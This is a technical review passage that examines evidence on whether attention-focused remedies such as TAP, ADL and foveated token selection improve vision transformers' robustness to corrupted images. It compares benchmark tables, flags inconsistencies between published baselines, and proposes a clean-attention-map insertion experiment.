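*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Foveated Dynamic Transformer (FDT), which can skip tokens altogether. It is named after the fovea, the small central part of the retina that sees fine detail.

FDT adds a foveation module and a fixation module to the DeiT block. The foveation module applies two small convolutions in sequence, giving three versions of each token that draw on progressively wider neighbourhoods. It builds every query, key and value by taking a third of the entries from each version. The fixation module then computes two numbers from each query and keeps the token if the first is larger. Only the kept tokens enter self-attention and the two-layer network, and the others pass unchanged to the next block. An extra training loss pushes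 the fraction of kept tokens towards a chosen target.

Selecting tokens could in principle protect attention, because a noisy token the model leaves out can't attract any weight. Akkaya and colleagues tested this on ImageNet100-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruptions to 100 of its classes.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Corrupted as a share of clean (%) |
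|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 80.9 | 56.0 | 69.2 |
| FDT, 20% budget | 75.4 | 48.2 | 63.9 |
| FDT, 50% budget | 81.9 | 57.8 | 70.6 |
| FDT, 100% budget | 84.5 | 62.9 | 74.4 |

Accuracy on corrupted images rises with the token budget and is highest when the model keeps every token. At that setting the fixation module does nothing, so the whole 6.9-point gain over DeiT-S comes from the foveation module. Selecting tokens reduces computation, by 35% at the 50% budget, but lowers accuracy on both clean and corrupted images.

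The gains at the 50% budget also resemble TAP's. Averaged over the five severities, accuracy rises by 2.5 to 3.0 points on the three noise types and by 6.0 on JPEG compression, but falls by 1.9 points on defocus blur and 1.7 on zoom blur. As with TAP, smoothing alone could explain this pattern. Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how stable attention was.

The ranking reverses under adversarial attacks. Averaged over the attacks, FDT scores 45.9% at the 20% budget and 32.5% at the full budget, compared with 26.3% for DeiT-S. Relying on fewer tokens thus helped against these attacks but hurt under ordinary corruption.

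## Whether the gains carry over to other models, corruptions and tasks

Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from one model, FAN-B-Hybrid, and one benchmark, ImageNet-C. TAP and ADL have been tested most widely beyond these. Guo and colleagues trained four kinds of transformer with both methods, tested two of the four on three more ImageNet benchmarks, and adapted one to label every pixel in street scenes.

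### Four transformers

| Model | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) | mCE, before and after | Extra correct answers per 100 corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 82.0, 82.4 | 48.5, 46.6 | 1.5 |
| Swin-B | 83.4, 84.0 | 54.4, 51.9 | 2.0 |
| RVT-B | 82.6, 83.1 | 46.8, 44.7 | 1.7 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9, 84.3 | 46.1, 43.7 | 1.9 |

The last column converts mCE using AlexNet's average error of about 79%. Clean accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so about three quarters of the gain on corrupted images is specific to corruption. FAN-B-Hybrid is about 20 points less accurate on corrupted images than on clean ones, and TAP and ADL together recover only about 1.5 of those points.

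Guo and colleagues give one result per model, without the spread over repeated training runs, which can be large. When Akkaya and colleagues trained each of their models three times on a colour-tinted version of 100 ImageNet classes, the standard deviation of clean accuracy ranged from 0.16 to 1.07 points across models. Results from training on all of ImageNet probably vary less, and luck alone would be unlikely to produce four gains out of four, all of about two points of mCE.

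A systematic difference in training is harder to rule out. The scores for the unmodified RVT-B and Swin-B match earlier published ones to the decimal, so Guo and colleagues probably took them from published tables or released models and trained only the modified versions. Any difference between their training setup and the original would then be included in the reported gain.

The result for Swin-B is the hardest to interpret. Its attention stays within small windows, and Guo and colleagues neither show overfocused maps for it nor explain how they adapted TAP and ADL to windows. If TAP pools neighbours before Swin divides the image, it passes information across window borders, which ordinary Swin layers can't do. That could improve the model whether or not it overfocuses. The code Guo and colleagues released has instructions for FAN and RVT but not for DeiT or Swin, so anyone checking the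 DeiT and Swin results would have to rebuild those models.

It is unclear how many of RVT-B's blocks use PAAS. The RVT paper seems to apply it in all 12, but one copy of the code applies it in only five. Xu and colleagues count 88.5 million parameters in RVT-B and 89.4 million in the version with TAP and ADL, while Guo and colleagues' tables list 91.8 and 92.1 million. RVT-B would have 88.5 million parameters with PAAS in five blocks, so its overfocused last layer probably uses ordinary attention and is weak evidence about PAAS.

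### Photographs, renditions and drawings

Guo and colleagues tested RVT-B and FAN-B-Hybrid on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-P. They mention ImageNet-Sketch but give no scores for it. Xu and colleagues later reported those scores.

| Benchmark | RVT-B | With TAP and ADL | FAN-B-Hybrid | With TAP and ADL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy (%) | 28.5 | 32.7 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy (%) | 48.7 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.6 |
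| ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy (%) | 36.0 | 38.6 | 40.8 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-P, mean flip rate (lower is better) | 31.9 | 29.6 | 31.3 | 29.2 |

ImageNet-P is the closest of these to a test of stability, and both models improved on it by about 7%.

The gains are largest on ImageNet-A, at 4.2 points for RVT-B. Its photographs are unaltered, so resistance to noise or blur can't be the reason. Better general accuracy may explain the gains, since small differences in accuracy on clean images go with large differences on ImageNet-A. FAN-B-Hybrid beats DeiT-B by 1.9 points on clean images and 12.2 on ImageNet-A. At that rate, a gain of 0.4 points on clean images would bring about 2.6 points on ImageNet-A, and FAN-B-Hybrid gained 2.7.

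That explanation doesn't account for the results of ADL alone, which raised ImageNet-A accuracy by 2.3 points on RVT-B and 1.8 on FAN-B-Hybrid while barely changing clean accuracy. Penalising similar attention rows seems to help with difficult photographs too. Perhaps gathering information from more varied places makes a model less likely to misclassify an image because of its background, but nobody has tested this.

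The sketches are the exception. RVT-B gained 2.6 points and FAN-B-Hybrid lost 0.1, so the benefit on unusual images depends on the model.

### Corruption by corruption

Guo and colleagues present TAP and ADL as protection against common corruptions in general. On FAN-B-Hybrid, 14 of the 15 ImageNet-C corruption errors fell. The falls are very uneven, though:

| Corruption | Error before | Error after | Fall |
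|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 53.3 | 46.8 | 6.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 40.1 | 33.9 | 6.3 |
| Shot noise | 39.3 | 34.2 | 5.0 |
| Impulse noise | 36.8 | 32.0 | 4.8 |
| Frost | 44.0 | 40.1 | 3.8 |
| Motion blur | 47.5 | 44.8 | 2.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 64.0 | 61.5 | 2.5 |
| JPEG compression | 51.9 | 49.6 | 2.3 |
| Snow | 40.2 | 38.1 | 2.1 |
| Contrast | 34.2 | 32.3 | 1.9 |
| Fog | 37.0 | 35.3 | 1.7 |
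| Zoom blur | 55.0 | 54.4 | 0.6 |
| Defocus blur | 51.6 | 51.3 | 0.3 |
| Brightness | 36.7 | 36.4 | 0.3 |
| Elastic distortion | 61.6 | 62.1 | −0.5 |

The gain averages 5.3 points on the three noise types and 1.5 on the four blur types. Noise accounts for 40% of the total gain but only a fifth of the corruption types, and noise and pixelation together account for 56% of the gain. Accuracy rose less on defocus blur, brightness and elastic distortion than on clean images, so TAP and ADL gave no protection against those three corruptions.

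The printed errors are also slightly inconsistent. These 15 average 43.5, while the reported mCE is 43.7. The supplement by Guo and colleagues lists the same errors as whole numbers, and three of them (defocus blur, contrast and elastic distortion) are a point higher than the main paper's figures would round to. The supplement's figures average 43.7. If they are correct, the error on defocus blur fell little or not at all, and the error on elastic distortion rose by about a point.

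A larger problem is that the published baselines disagree. Xu and colleagues report the same mCE of 46.1 for the unmodified FAN-B-Hybrid, but different errors on individual corruptions. Their Gaussian noise error is 36.5, against 40.1 in Guo and colleagues' table. The original FAN paper supports the lower figure. In it, Zhou and colleagues report 67.6% accuracy under Gaussian noise, which is an error rate of 32.4%. Dividing that by AlexNet's 88.6% gives a corruption error of 36.6.

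The choice of baseline changes the whole pattern. The next table subtracts the same modified model's errors from each one.

| Corruption family | Average fall, Guo and colleagues' baseline | Share of total | Average fall, Xu and colleagues' baseline | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 types) | 5.3 | 40% | 2.6 | 20% |
| Blur (4 types) | 1.5 | 15% | 2.8 | 29% |
| Weather (4 types) | 2.0 | 20% | 2.6 | 26% |
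| Digital (4 types) | 2.5 | 25% | 2.5 | 25% |

Against the second baseline, TAP's gain is spread almost evenly, which makes the claim of general protection look much stronger. This comparison also weakens the argument that TAP works mainly by smoothing noise, because the average gain on noise drops from 3.3 points to 0.5, while blur goes from no gain to 1.2 points.

Image handling may explain the discrepancy. ImageNet-C images are already 224 pixels wide, but some test scripts enlarge them slightly before cropping them back to that size, which softens noise and makes blurred images slightly blurrier. Xu and colleagues' baseline has lower errors than Guo and colleagues' on all three noise types and higher errors on all four blurs, as would be expected if Xu and colleagues enlarged the images. In that case, the modified model should be compared only with the baseline that Guo and colleagues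 tested in the same way, and the gain is concentrated on noise after all. But if the two groups tested different trained copies of FAN-B-Hybrid, the noise gain comes partly from an unusually weak baseline. Running the trained models with and without TAP and ADL through one script would show which explanation is right.

### Street scenes

In segmentation, the model assigns a class such as road, car or person to every pixel. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). The score for each class is the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region, divided by the number in either, and the mIoU is the average over the classes. If a model marks 90 pixels as road, 100 pixels are actually road and 80 are in both groups, the score for road is 80/110, or 73%.

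Guo and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained FAN-B-Hybrid on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in good conditions. They then tested it on Cityscapes-C, which applies 16 artificial corruptions to those photographs, and on ACDC, which contains photographs taken in real fog, rain or snow, or at night.

| Model | Cityscapes (mIoU, %) | Cityscapes-C (mIoU, %) | ACDC (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
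| FAN-B-Hybrid | 82.2 | 67.3 | 60.6 |
| With TAP | 82.7 | 69.2 | 62.7 |
| With ADL | 82.4 | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| With both | 82.9 | 69.7 | 63.6 |

The gains on Cityscapes-C were more concentrated in noise than those on ImageNet-C, according to the individual scores in the supplement. The average gain was 6.1 points for the four noise types, 2.3 for the four digital corruptions, 1.7 for the four weather corruptions and 0.5 for the four blurs. Noise accounted for 57% of the total gain and JPEG compression for another 15%. Following earlier work on segmentation, Zhou and colleagues scored noise at only three of the five severity levels, which leaves out some of the hardest noisy images.

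Guo and colleagues evidently compared their new models with a segmentation model that another group had trained. Fifteen of the baseline's 16 scores on Cityscapes-C are identical to those that Zhou and colleagues published for their own FAN-B-Hybrid. The sixteenth, for Gaussian blur, is 69.3 in one table and 70.3 in the other, which may be a typing error. If 70.3 is correct, the score for Gaussian blur fell by half a point.

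This could explain why TAP and ADL together gain only 2.4 points on Cityscapes-C, when they gain 1.9 and 2.1 points separately. On ImageNet-C, the combined gain was more than four fifths of the sum of the separate gains. The effects of the two remedies may overlap, or a difference in training setup may have raised all three modified models by a similar amount. Retraining the plain model with the same code would distinguish between these explanations.

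ACDC is the more convincing test, because its corruptions are real and look very different from the benchmark's synthetic ones. The gain was 5.1 points at night, 3.7 in snow, 2.7 in rain and 0.5 in fog. Night photographs are often noisy because the camera amplifies a weak signal, so the largest gain may again come from handling noise better. But they are also dark and full of glare, and Guo and colleagues don't separate these effects. The model still scores only 51.0% at night.

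They didn't test object detection, where the model draws a box around each object. Zhou and colleagues had already measured FAN on COCO-C, a detection benchmark with corrupted images, so there is a baseline for comparison.

### Adversarial attacks

TAP and ADL together raised FAN-B-Hybrid's accuracy from 30.5% to 32.2% under PGD, an attack that changes the pixels in several small steps to raise the model's error.

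Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the released models, and only FAN improved:

| Model | Accuracy under PGD (%) | With TAP and ADL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 15.0 | 18.6 |
| RVT-B | 29.9 | 27.6 |

FAN also improved under the other three attacks tested, by 1.6 to 3.8 points. RVT-B did worse under all three, but the unmodified RVT-B in those tests had been pretrained on a larger dataset, so only the PGD result is a fair comparison for that model. Both groups describe a five-step attack with the same step size, yet their scores for the unmodified FAN differ by a factor of two. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, and whether the change helps or hurts depends on the model.

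RVT-B's attention is more concentrated than FAN's, and in Guo and colleagues' figures TAP and ADL change both models' attention maps in similar ways. If steadier attention protected models in general, RVT-B should have gained the most, but it did not.

### What else buys two points of mCE

The value of a 2.4-point gain depends on how it compares with the gains from other changes. In the next table, the figures for model size and pretraining data come from Zhou and colleagues, and those for extra layers and AdaNCA come from Xu and colleagues. AdaNCA is Xu and colleagues' recurrent module that mixes neighbouring tokens.

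| Change | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) | mCE, before and after | Change in mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP and ADL in FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9, 84.3 | 46.1, 43.7 | −2.4 |
| FAN-L-Hybrid instead of FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9, 84.3 | 45.2, 43.0 | −2.2 |
| Extra layers in Swin-B | 83.4, 83.3 | 54.3, 53.2 | −1.1 |
| Extra layers in ConViT-B | 82.4, 82.7 | 46.9, 45.2 | −1.7 |
| AdaNCA in FAN-B-Hybrid | 83.9, 84.1 | 46.1, 44.7 | −1.4 |
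| AdaNCA in Swin-B | 83.4, 83.7 | 54.3, 51.5 | −2.8 |
| AdaNCA in RVT-B | 82.7, 83.3 | 46.8, 43.2 | −3.6 |
| More pretraining data for a small ViT | 79.9, 81.8 | 56.2, 54.2 | −2.0 |
| More pretraining data for FAN-L-Hybrid | 84.3, 86.5 | 43.0, 35.8 | −7.2 |

TAP and ADL improve FAN-B-Hybrid about as much as moving to the next larger model, which needs about 50% more parameters and computation. They add almost no computation when the model runs, so they are worthwhile for someone who has to train a model of this size from scratch.

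AdaNCA does better than TAP and ADL on RVT-B, slightly better on Swin-B and worse on FAN-B-Hybrid. Xu and colleagues designed it without reference to overfocusing. They inserted two or three modules between groups of similar layers and trained without ADL. A method can therefore produce gains of this size without targeting concentrated attention, and such gains are weak evidence that concentrated attention was the problem.

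Pretraining on more data can improve accuracy on corrupted images far more than TAP and ADL do. The last two rows compare training on the usual ImageNet with pretraining on ImageNet-22k, which is about ten times as large and has some 22,000 classes. The small transformer gained only as much as TAP and ADL give a larger one, but FAN-L-Hybrid gained three times as much. With the extra data, FAN-B-Hybrid, the model in most of the experiments on TAP and ADL, went from 66.4% to 70.5% accuracy on corrupted images, a gain of 4.1 points compared with about 1.9 from TAP and ADL. Its clean accuracy also rose by 1.7 points, so 2.4 points of the gain are specific to corruption, compared with 1.5 for TAP and ADL.

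The two approaches seem to help with different kinds of corruption. The table gives the gain in FAN-B-Hybrid's accuracy, with Guo and colleagues' results converted from corruption errors.

| Corruption | Gain from ImageNet-22k (points) | Gain from TAP and ADL (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse) | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Blur (motion, defocus, frosted glass) | 6.1 | 1.5 |

Measured against the other published baseline, the gain on noise from TAP and ADL would be about half as large, but more data would still help much more on blur. Frosted-glass blur, the corruption that FAN-B-Hybrid handles worst, improved by 8.4 points with more data and by about 2 with TAP and ADL. Models probably learn to recognise objects without fine detail by seeing many more objects, which no change to the attention map can replace. Since the two approaches give their largest gains on different corruptions,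 the gains might add up. Guo and colleagues trained only Base-size models and only on ImageNet-1k, so it is unknown whether TAP and ADL still help after large-scale pretraining.

### Recent backbones

The strongest pretrained models are now far ahead of all these scores. Papers With Code 2's *RVT-Ti* page, which draws on an archive of published results, lists 28.2 as the best mCE on ImageNet-C. The largest DINOv2 achieved it with frozen weights and only a linear classifier trained on top. Newer models may have beaten it since the archive closed. FAN-B-Hybrid with TAP and ADL is 15.5 points behind, or about 12 more wrong answers per hundred corrupted images. The comparison isn't a fair test of the methods, since DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and its largest version has about 20 times as many parameters. But it does show that most of the progress on corruption has come from larger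 models and more training data.

The model with the best score on the list is also the DINOv2 model whose high-norm tokens led Darcet and colleagues to propose registers, so it has strong attention sinks among its image patches. Concentrated attention evidently doesn't prevent a model from handling corruption well, though the same model might do better without the sinks.

Developers of large backbones have dealt with those sinks by adding registers. DINOv3, the 2025 successor to DINOv2, includes four as standard. None of its training losses penalises similar attention rows. Its developers wanted clean features for individual patches, a different aim from Guo and colleagues'. ADL would also make training such models more demanding, because it needs the full attention map at every step, and fast implementations of attention avoid storing that map.

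TAP and ADL have since appeared mainly in the comparison tables of later robustness papers. Xu and colleagues compared against the released models without retraining them, so their ImageNet-C scores for the two models repeat the original ones and are not a replication. Ponnock trained with ADL independently and found no measurable gain in robustness, but the models were small and were copying a teacher's attention. The most useful replication would be modest in size. It would train FAN-B-Hybrid several times with and without the two remedies, using the same code, and test every model with the same script. This would show how much of the 2.4 points remains and which corruptions it comes from.

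## Whether unstable attention causes the errors

In their work on occluded patches, Guo and colleagues write that the vulnerability of vision transformers "mainly stems from the unstable self-attention mechanism". In their paper on overfocusing, Guo and colleagues hypothesize something similar and give the best evidence for it. Among the four versions of FAN-B-Hybrid they compare, those with steadier attention under Gaussian noise also have lower mCE.

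| Version of FAN-B-Hybrid | Attention stability under Gaussian noise | mCE | Corruption error for Gaussian noise | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Lowest | 46.1 | 40.1 | 39.6 |
| With TAP | Higher | 44.9 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| With ADL | Much higher | 44.4 | 35.6 | 41.4 |
| With both | Highest | 43.7 | 33.9 | 42.3 |

The four models' matching order on stability and mCE is weaker evidence than the 1-in-24 chance of a random match would imply, because the first model has neither remedy and the last has both. Those two would come first and last on both measures even if each remedy raised stability and lowered mCE for unrelated reasons. Only the order of TAP and ADL is informative, and it had a one-in-two chance of matching at random.

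The sizes of the improvements fit poorly with the claim that unstable attention causes the errors. Going from TAP to ADL greatly increases stability but lowers the error on Gaussian noise by only 0.4 points. Adding TAP to ADL lowers it by another 1.7 points, although attention is already very stable with ADL alone. The four versions also rank in the same order on ImageNet-A, where attention shift can't be measured because the photographs have no clean copies. The versions may simply differ in general quality. They also share one architecture and have one reported result each, and the stability scores cover one corruption while mCE covers 15.

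### Splitting the change in a layer's output

An attention head outputs AV, the attention map multiplied by the value vectors. Corruption can change both. If A and V come from the clean image and A′ and V′ from its corrupted copy, adding and subtracting A′V gives

A′V′ − AV = (A′ − A)V + A′(V′ − V)

The first term is the effect of the attention shift, measured on clean content. The second is the damage to the content, weighted by the new attention. If unstable attention causes the errors, the first term must be large and harmful.

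In this example, one row of an attention map has two input tokens with clean weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and each value vector is a single number. The table shows four ways noise could change the output. The last column gives the output with the clean weights restored and the noisy values kept.

| Case | Values, clean then noisy | Noisy weights | Output, clean then noisy | Shift term | Content term | Noisy output with clean weights |
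|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift dominates | 10, 2 then 9, 2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 9.2 then 3.4 | −5.6 | −0.2 | 8.3 |
| Content damage dominates | 10, 2 then 4, 2 | 0.85, 0.15 | 9.2 then 3.7 | −0.4 | −5.1 | 3.8 |
| Both tokens carry the same value | 10, 10 then 10, 10 | 0.2, 0.8 | 10 then 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Attention leaves a damaged token | 10, 9 then 4, 9 | 0.2, 0.8 | 9.9 then 8.0 | −0.7 | −1.2 | 4.5 |

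In the first case, the output drops because attention moves from a token with value 10 to one with value 2, and restoring the clean weights recovers most of the drop. In the second, attention barely moves, but the token it focuses on has lost most of its value, so restoring the weights recovers almost none of the drop.

The cosine similarity between the clean and noisy attention weights is 0.35 in the first, third and fourth cases, but the shift in attention is harmful in one, harmless in another and useful in the fourth. There, the head outputs 8.0 after its attention shifts, which is much closer to the clean output of 9.9 than the 4.5 it would output with its clean attention.

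The fourth case resembles what Gu and colleagues saw in DeiT, which attended less to corrupted patches on the main object. *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023) argues that the attention mechanism makes the transformer resistant to naturally corrupted patches but vulnerable to adversarial ones. The evidence is mostly attention maps, which make a protective shift plausible but don't measure how much accuracy it preserves.

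The split also depends on the order of the steps. An equally valid version is (A′ − A)V′ + A(V′ − V), which measures the shift on noisy content. For the fourth case, this gives a shift term of +3.5 and a content term of −5.4, so the shift now looks helpful. A study using this method should report both versions. Neither measures damage that bypasses attention, which occurs because each layer adds the head's output to a token that is itself corrupted.

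### Steady maps that select nothing

Perfectly diagonal and perfectly uniform attention maps don't depend on the image, so both have a stability of 1 and a shift term of zero. With a diagonal map, the content term is V′ − V, and each token receives all the damage to its own content. A uniform map averages the damage over all the tokens. If the noise in the values is independent across tokens, averaging over 196 of them reduces its spread to about 7% of the original. The stability score doesn't measure this difference between the maps.

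ADL's gain in stability could therefore come entirely from the diagonal heads. Suppose each of a layer's eight heads averages 0.3 and two become perfectly diagonal. The layer's average rises to 0.48, although the other six are no more stable.

Guo and colleagues could reply that the diagonal heads are meant to keep out damage from other patches. That may well help, but the benefit would come from less mixing between patches, not from choosing the right tokens more reliably. To separate the two, one could measure the similarity between each head's clean and corrupted maps of the same image, then subtract the average similarity between its maps of two unrelated clean images. Diagonal and uniform heads would score about 0, while a head that follows the content of the image, even under noise, would score well above 0.

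VARS-S, the fixed-dictionary version of VARS, is another example of steady attention without better accuracy. In the maps that Shi and colleagues publish, its attention stays steady under corruption but is less sharp than that of the other two versions. It also has a worse mCE than ordinary attention in both DeiT* and RVT*. The maps cover only a few images, so they are a counterexample to a strict rule that steadier attention means fewer errors, but they do not measure how the two are related.

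### Networks without attention

The convolutional network ConvNeXt-B uses the same mixing weights for every image, so its mixing is perfectly stable and its shift term is always zero. It still has the same mCE, 46.8, as RVT-B, a transformer with highly concentrated attention.

ConvNeXt-B, which has no self-attention, loses about 20.8 points of accuracy between clean and corrupted images when mCE is converted to an error rate using AlexNet's average error. RVT-B loses about 19.6 and FAN-B-Hybrid about 20.3. Damage to content alone is therefore enough to cause a loss of this size.

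Still, two architectures can fail equally often for different reasons. RVT-B might lose much of its accuracy to attention shift but resist other kinds of damage better than ConvNeXt-B does. The comparison therefore shows that steady mixing doesn't guarantee robustness, but not how much of a transformer's accuracy loss comes from attention shift.

Evidence from convolutional networks also weakens the argument from correlation. *AR2* (2025) examines class activation maps, heat maps of the image regions that support a network's prediction. In ordinary convolutional networks, these maps shift or break up under corruption, and the misalignment correlates strongly with the loss of accuracy. The network computes the maps from its features and doesn't use them to mix information, so the shifts are a symptom of damaged features. The paper also reports that training the network to keep its maps consistent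 between clean and corrupted images makes it more accurate on corrupted ones. Both findings in a transformer would therefore not prove that shifting attention maps caused the errors.

### Training changes features as well

None of the remedies that Guo and colleagues tested changes attention alone. TAP pools the tokens before the layer computes queries, keys and values, so it smooths the content as well as the attention scores. RSPC aligns the outputs of whole layers, which reduces the sum of the shift and content terms. Guo and colleagues attribute RSPC's gains to more stable attention, but the gains could also come from more stable content, and their loss can't separate the two explanations.

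ADL comes closest to a clean test because its penalty applies directly to the attention map. But the penalty's gradient also reaches every weight in the earlier layers, and the value matrices can adapt to the new maps over 300 epochs.

Ponnock gives the clearest example of stability and corruption accuracy diverging, in small vision transformers trained in three ways. The similarity figures compare the queries and keys of clean images with those of their corrupted copies.

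| Training | Query similarity | Key similarity | Share of clean accuracy kept on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a teacher's attention | 0.795 | 0.760 | 70.7–71.2% |
| From scratch | 0.734 | 0.736 | 72.2% |
| Fine-tuning a pretrained network | 0.733 | 0.729 | 75.5% |

The models with the steadiest queries and keys kept the smallest share of their accuracy. The ImageNet-C figures for the other two methods come from one training run each, so the ranking could change. Regardless of the ranking, something other than attention improved one of the attention-copying models, which went from 64.5% to 70.7% between epoch 145 and the end of training while the structure of its attention stayed the same.

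Fine-tuning experiments by Gao and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether unstable attention causes the errors. They trained sparse autoencoders, which represent a layer's activations using a small number of active features, on the next-to-last layer of a ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning on blurred images raised accuracy on blur by about ten points and changed the entropy of attention, but the features of clean and blurred images were no more alike than before. This is what one would expect if the change in attention caused the improvement. Fine-tuning on noisy images also improved accuracy, but attention entropy in the later layers changed much less. Entropy doesn't measure where attention goes, so neither result settles the question.

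### Attention maps from another model

*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2024) controls attention directly by taking it from a second network, the teacher, which is a ViT-L pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches. In attention copy, a new network uses the teacher's attention map in every layer and learns everything else from scratch. In attention distillation, the new network computes its own maps, and an extra loss pulls them towards the teacher's. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on ImageNet and four shifted test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set in the style of the original validation images.

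| Test set | From scratch | Attention copy | Attention distillation | Fine-tuning all of the teacher's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 32.0 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.9 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 76.4 |

Copying the attention maps alone recovers 69% to 78% of the gain from fine-tuning on the shifted sets, so attention patterns affect accuracy on unusual images. The rest of the gain depends on features. Distillation matches fine-tuning exactly on ImageNet but trails it by 0.5 to 2.8 points on all four shifted sets.

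These results concern the quality of attention rather than its stability. The teacher receives the same unusual image as the student, so its maps can shift, and Li and colleagues did not test ImageNet-C. But attention copy already takes its maps from a separate network, so stability would be easy to test by showing the teacher the clean photograph and the student the corrupted copy.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, found that using another model's attention maps can also make a student worse. They tried 20 teachers from 11 model families. With teachers from four of those families (DINOv2, DINOv2 with registers, CLIP and BEiTv2), the student did worse than one trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 points. The difference between helpful and harmful teachers persisted on shifted images. Distilling attention from a small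 DeiT raised ImageNet-A accuracy from 9.2% to 17.6%, while distilling it from a small DINOv2 lowered it to 6.0%.

The transfers failed because the networks didn't match. DINOv2, for example, uses LayerScale, a learned scaling of each layer's output that the standard student lacks. Adding the teacher's missing components to the student, with random starting values, reversed the failure in all four families. How well a map located objects didn't predict whether it transferred, since DeiT-B's maps were correct 51.6% of the time and DINOv2-B's 69.8%, but only DeiT's transferred. Whether an attention map works therefore depends on the network that uses it. A test of the causal claim should insert a model's own clean maps, because another model's maps may fail for reasons unrelated to corruption.

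### Restoring clean activations

Another method is to run a model on a clean image, store an internal activation, and insert it while the model processes the corrupted copy. If the output recovers, the activation that was replaced contributed to the error. Two studies from 2026 apply this method to the vision encoders of models that combine images and text.

In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) restored one token in one layer at a time, starting with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They measured the share of the lost score that each token recovered. Across 100 images, this share had a correlation of only 0.062 with the overlap between the token's patch and the object named in the text. In larger models the correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.09 under both blur and added noise. Single tokens could still matter a great deal, and the most influential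 one in Qwen-2.5 recovered an average of 54% of the loss under noise and 80% under blur.

Influential tokens away from the object would be consistent with a model that stores shared information in a few background patches. But the overlap measure is biased against small patches because it divides the shared area by the total area the patch and object cover. A patch lying wholly inside an object 20 times its size scores only 0.05, so one of the paper's main examples, an influential token with an overlap of 0.049, could be entirely on its target. Chance also inflates the recovered shares of the top tokens, because they are the largest of many values.

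Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, address the question more directly by restoring the output of a single attention step or a single two-layer network. They tested three models that pass image tokens to a language model. The models answered multiple-choice questions about photographs of real scenes, corrupted with each of the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types at the highest severity. Corruption lowered the models' accuracy by 8.1, 12.3 and 10.4 points. The restoration test used 100 images per corruption and measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead over the wrong ones was recovered.

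With one exception, restoring a single component recovered no more than about half of the loss. The exception was the last two-layer network in Ovis2-4B, which supplies most of its block's output, so restoring it is almost the same as restoring everything. Which components helped depended on the model. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, restoring two groups of attention steps, one halfway through the encoder and one at its end, helped for nearly every corruption. Restoring the first block's two-layer network, which runs before deep attention maps can shift, recovered most of the loss from blur and digital corruptions. In InternVL3-2B, no component helped much.

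Restoring an attention step replaces A′V′ with AV, which removes the shift and content terms together. The results therefore show that damage passes through attention, but not that the attention weights cause it. Restoring only the map in one block should seldom do better than restoring that block's whole output, so it can probably recover at most about half the loss. Steadying the maps in every block at once could recover more.

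In tests with Gaussian noise, Piórczyński and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the tokens in the final encoder block with clean ones. Replacing about a third of the patches recovered half of the lost accuracy. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, choosing the patches with the largest clean activations worked no better than choosing at random, and often slightly worse. If most of the damage were in a few high-norm tokens by that stage, restoring them first should have worked much better.

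### Changing attention alone

Two published experiments change attention weights at test time without changing the trained weights. In one, Gu and colleagues adjust the softmax temperature to defend against optimised patches. The temperature directly changes only the attention map, so the defence's success is good evidence that attention captured by the patch causes some of the errors under that attack. It is not evidence that the same happens under ordinary noise.

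The other study, *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), tests a robot model that chooses actions from camera images when one camera goes black. The experiment adds a number g to the scores of a chosen group of tokens before softmax, which multiplies their unnormalised weights by e^g. This recovered 6.4% of the gain it was meant to reproduce, apparently the gain from training on blackouts, with a 95% interval from 0 to 12.9%. Pushing attention towards the robot's own state with g = 4 cut the success rate from 24.7% to zero. Redirecting attention therefore achieved little, but a black image has no content to attend to, so the result is weak evidence about noise or blur.

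### The experiment that would decide it

No published work appears to have inserted clean attention maps into a model while it classifies ImageNet-C images. The test needs no training. One could run FAN-B-Hybrid on a clean image, store the attention map of every head in every layer, then run the model on the corrupted copy with the stored maps in place of its own. The values would still come from the corrupted image. A second run would put the corrupted image's maps into a clean pass. The accuracies on corrupted images below are estimates from mCE.

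| Maps from | Content from | Accuracy if attention shift causes most errors | Accuracy if content damage causes most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Clean image | 83.9% | 83.9% |
| Corrupted image | Corrupted image | About 64% | About 64% |
| Clean image | Corrupted image | Close to 84% | Close to 64% |
| Corrupted image | Clean image | Close to 64% | Close to 84% |

If clean maps lowered accuracy on corrupted images, the shift would be protecting the model, as in the fourth two-token case. Results in between would measure how much each kind of damage contributes. They should be reported separately for each corruption, since the Qwen result suggests that blur damages content early.

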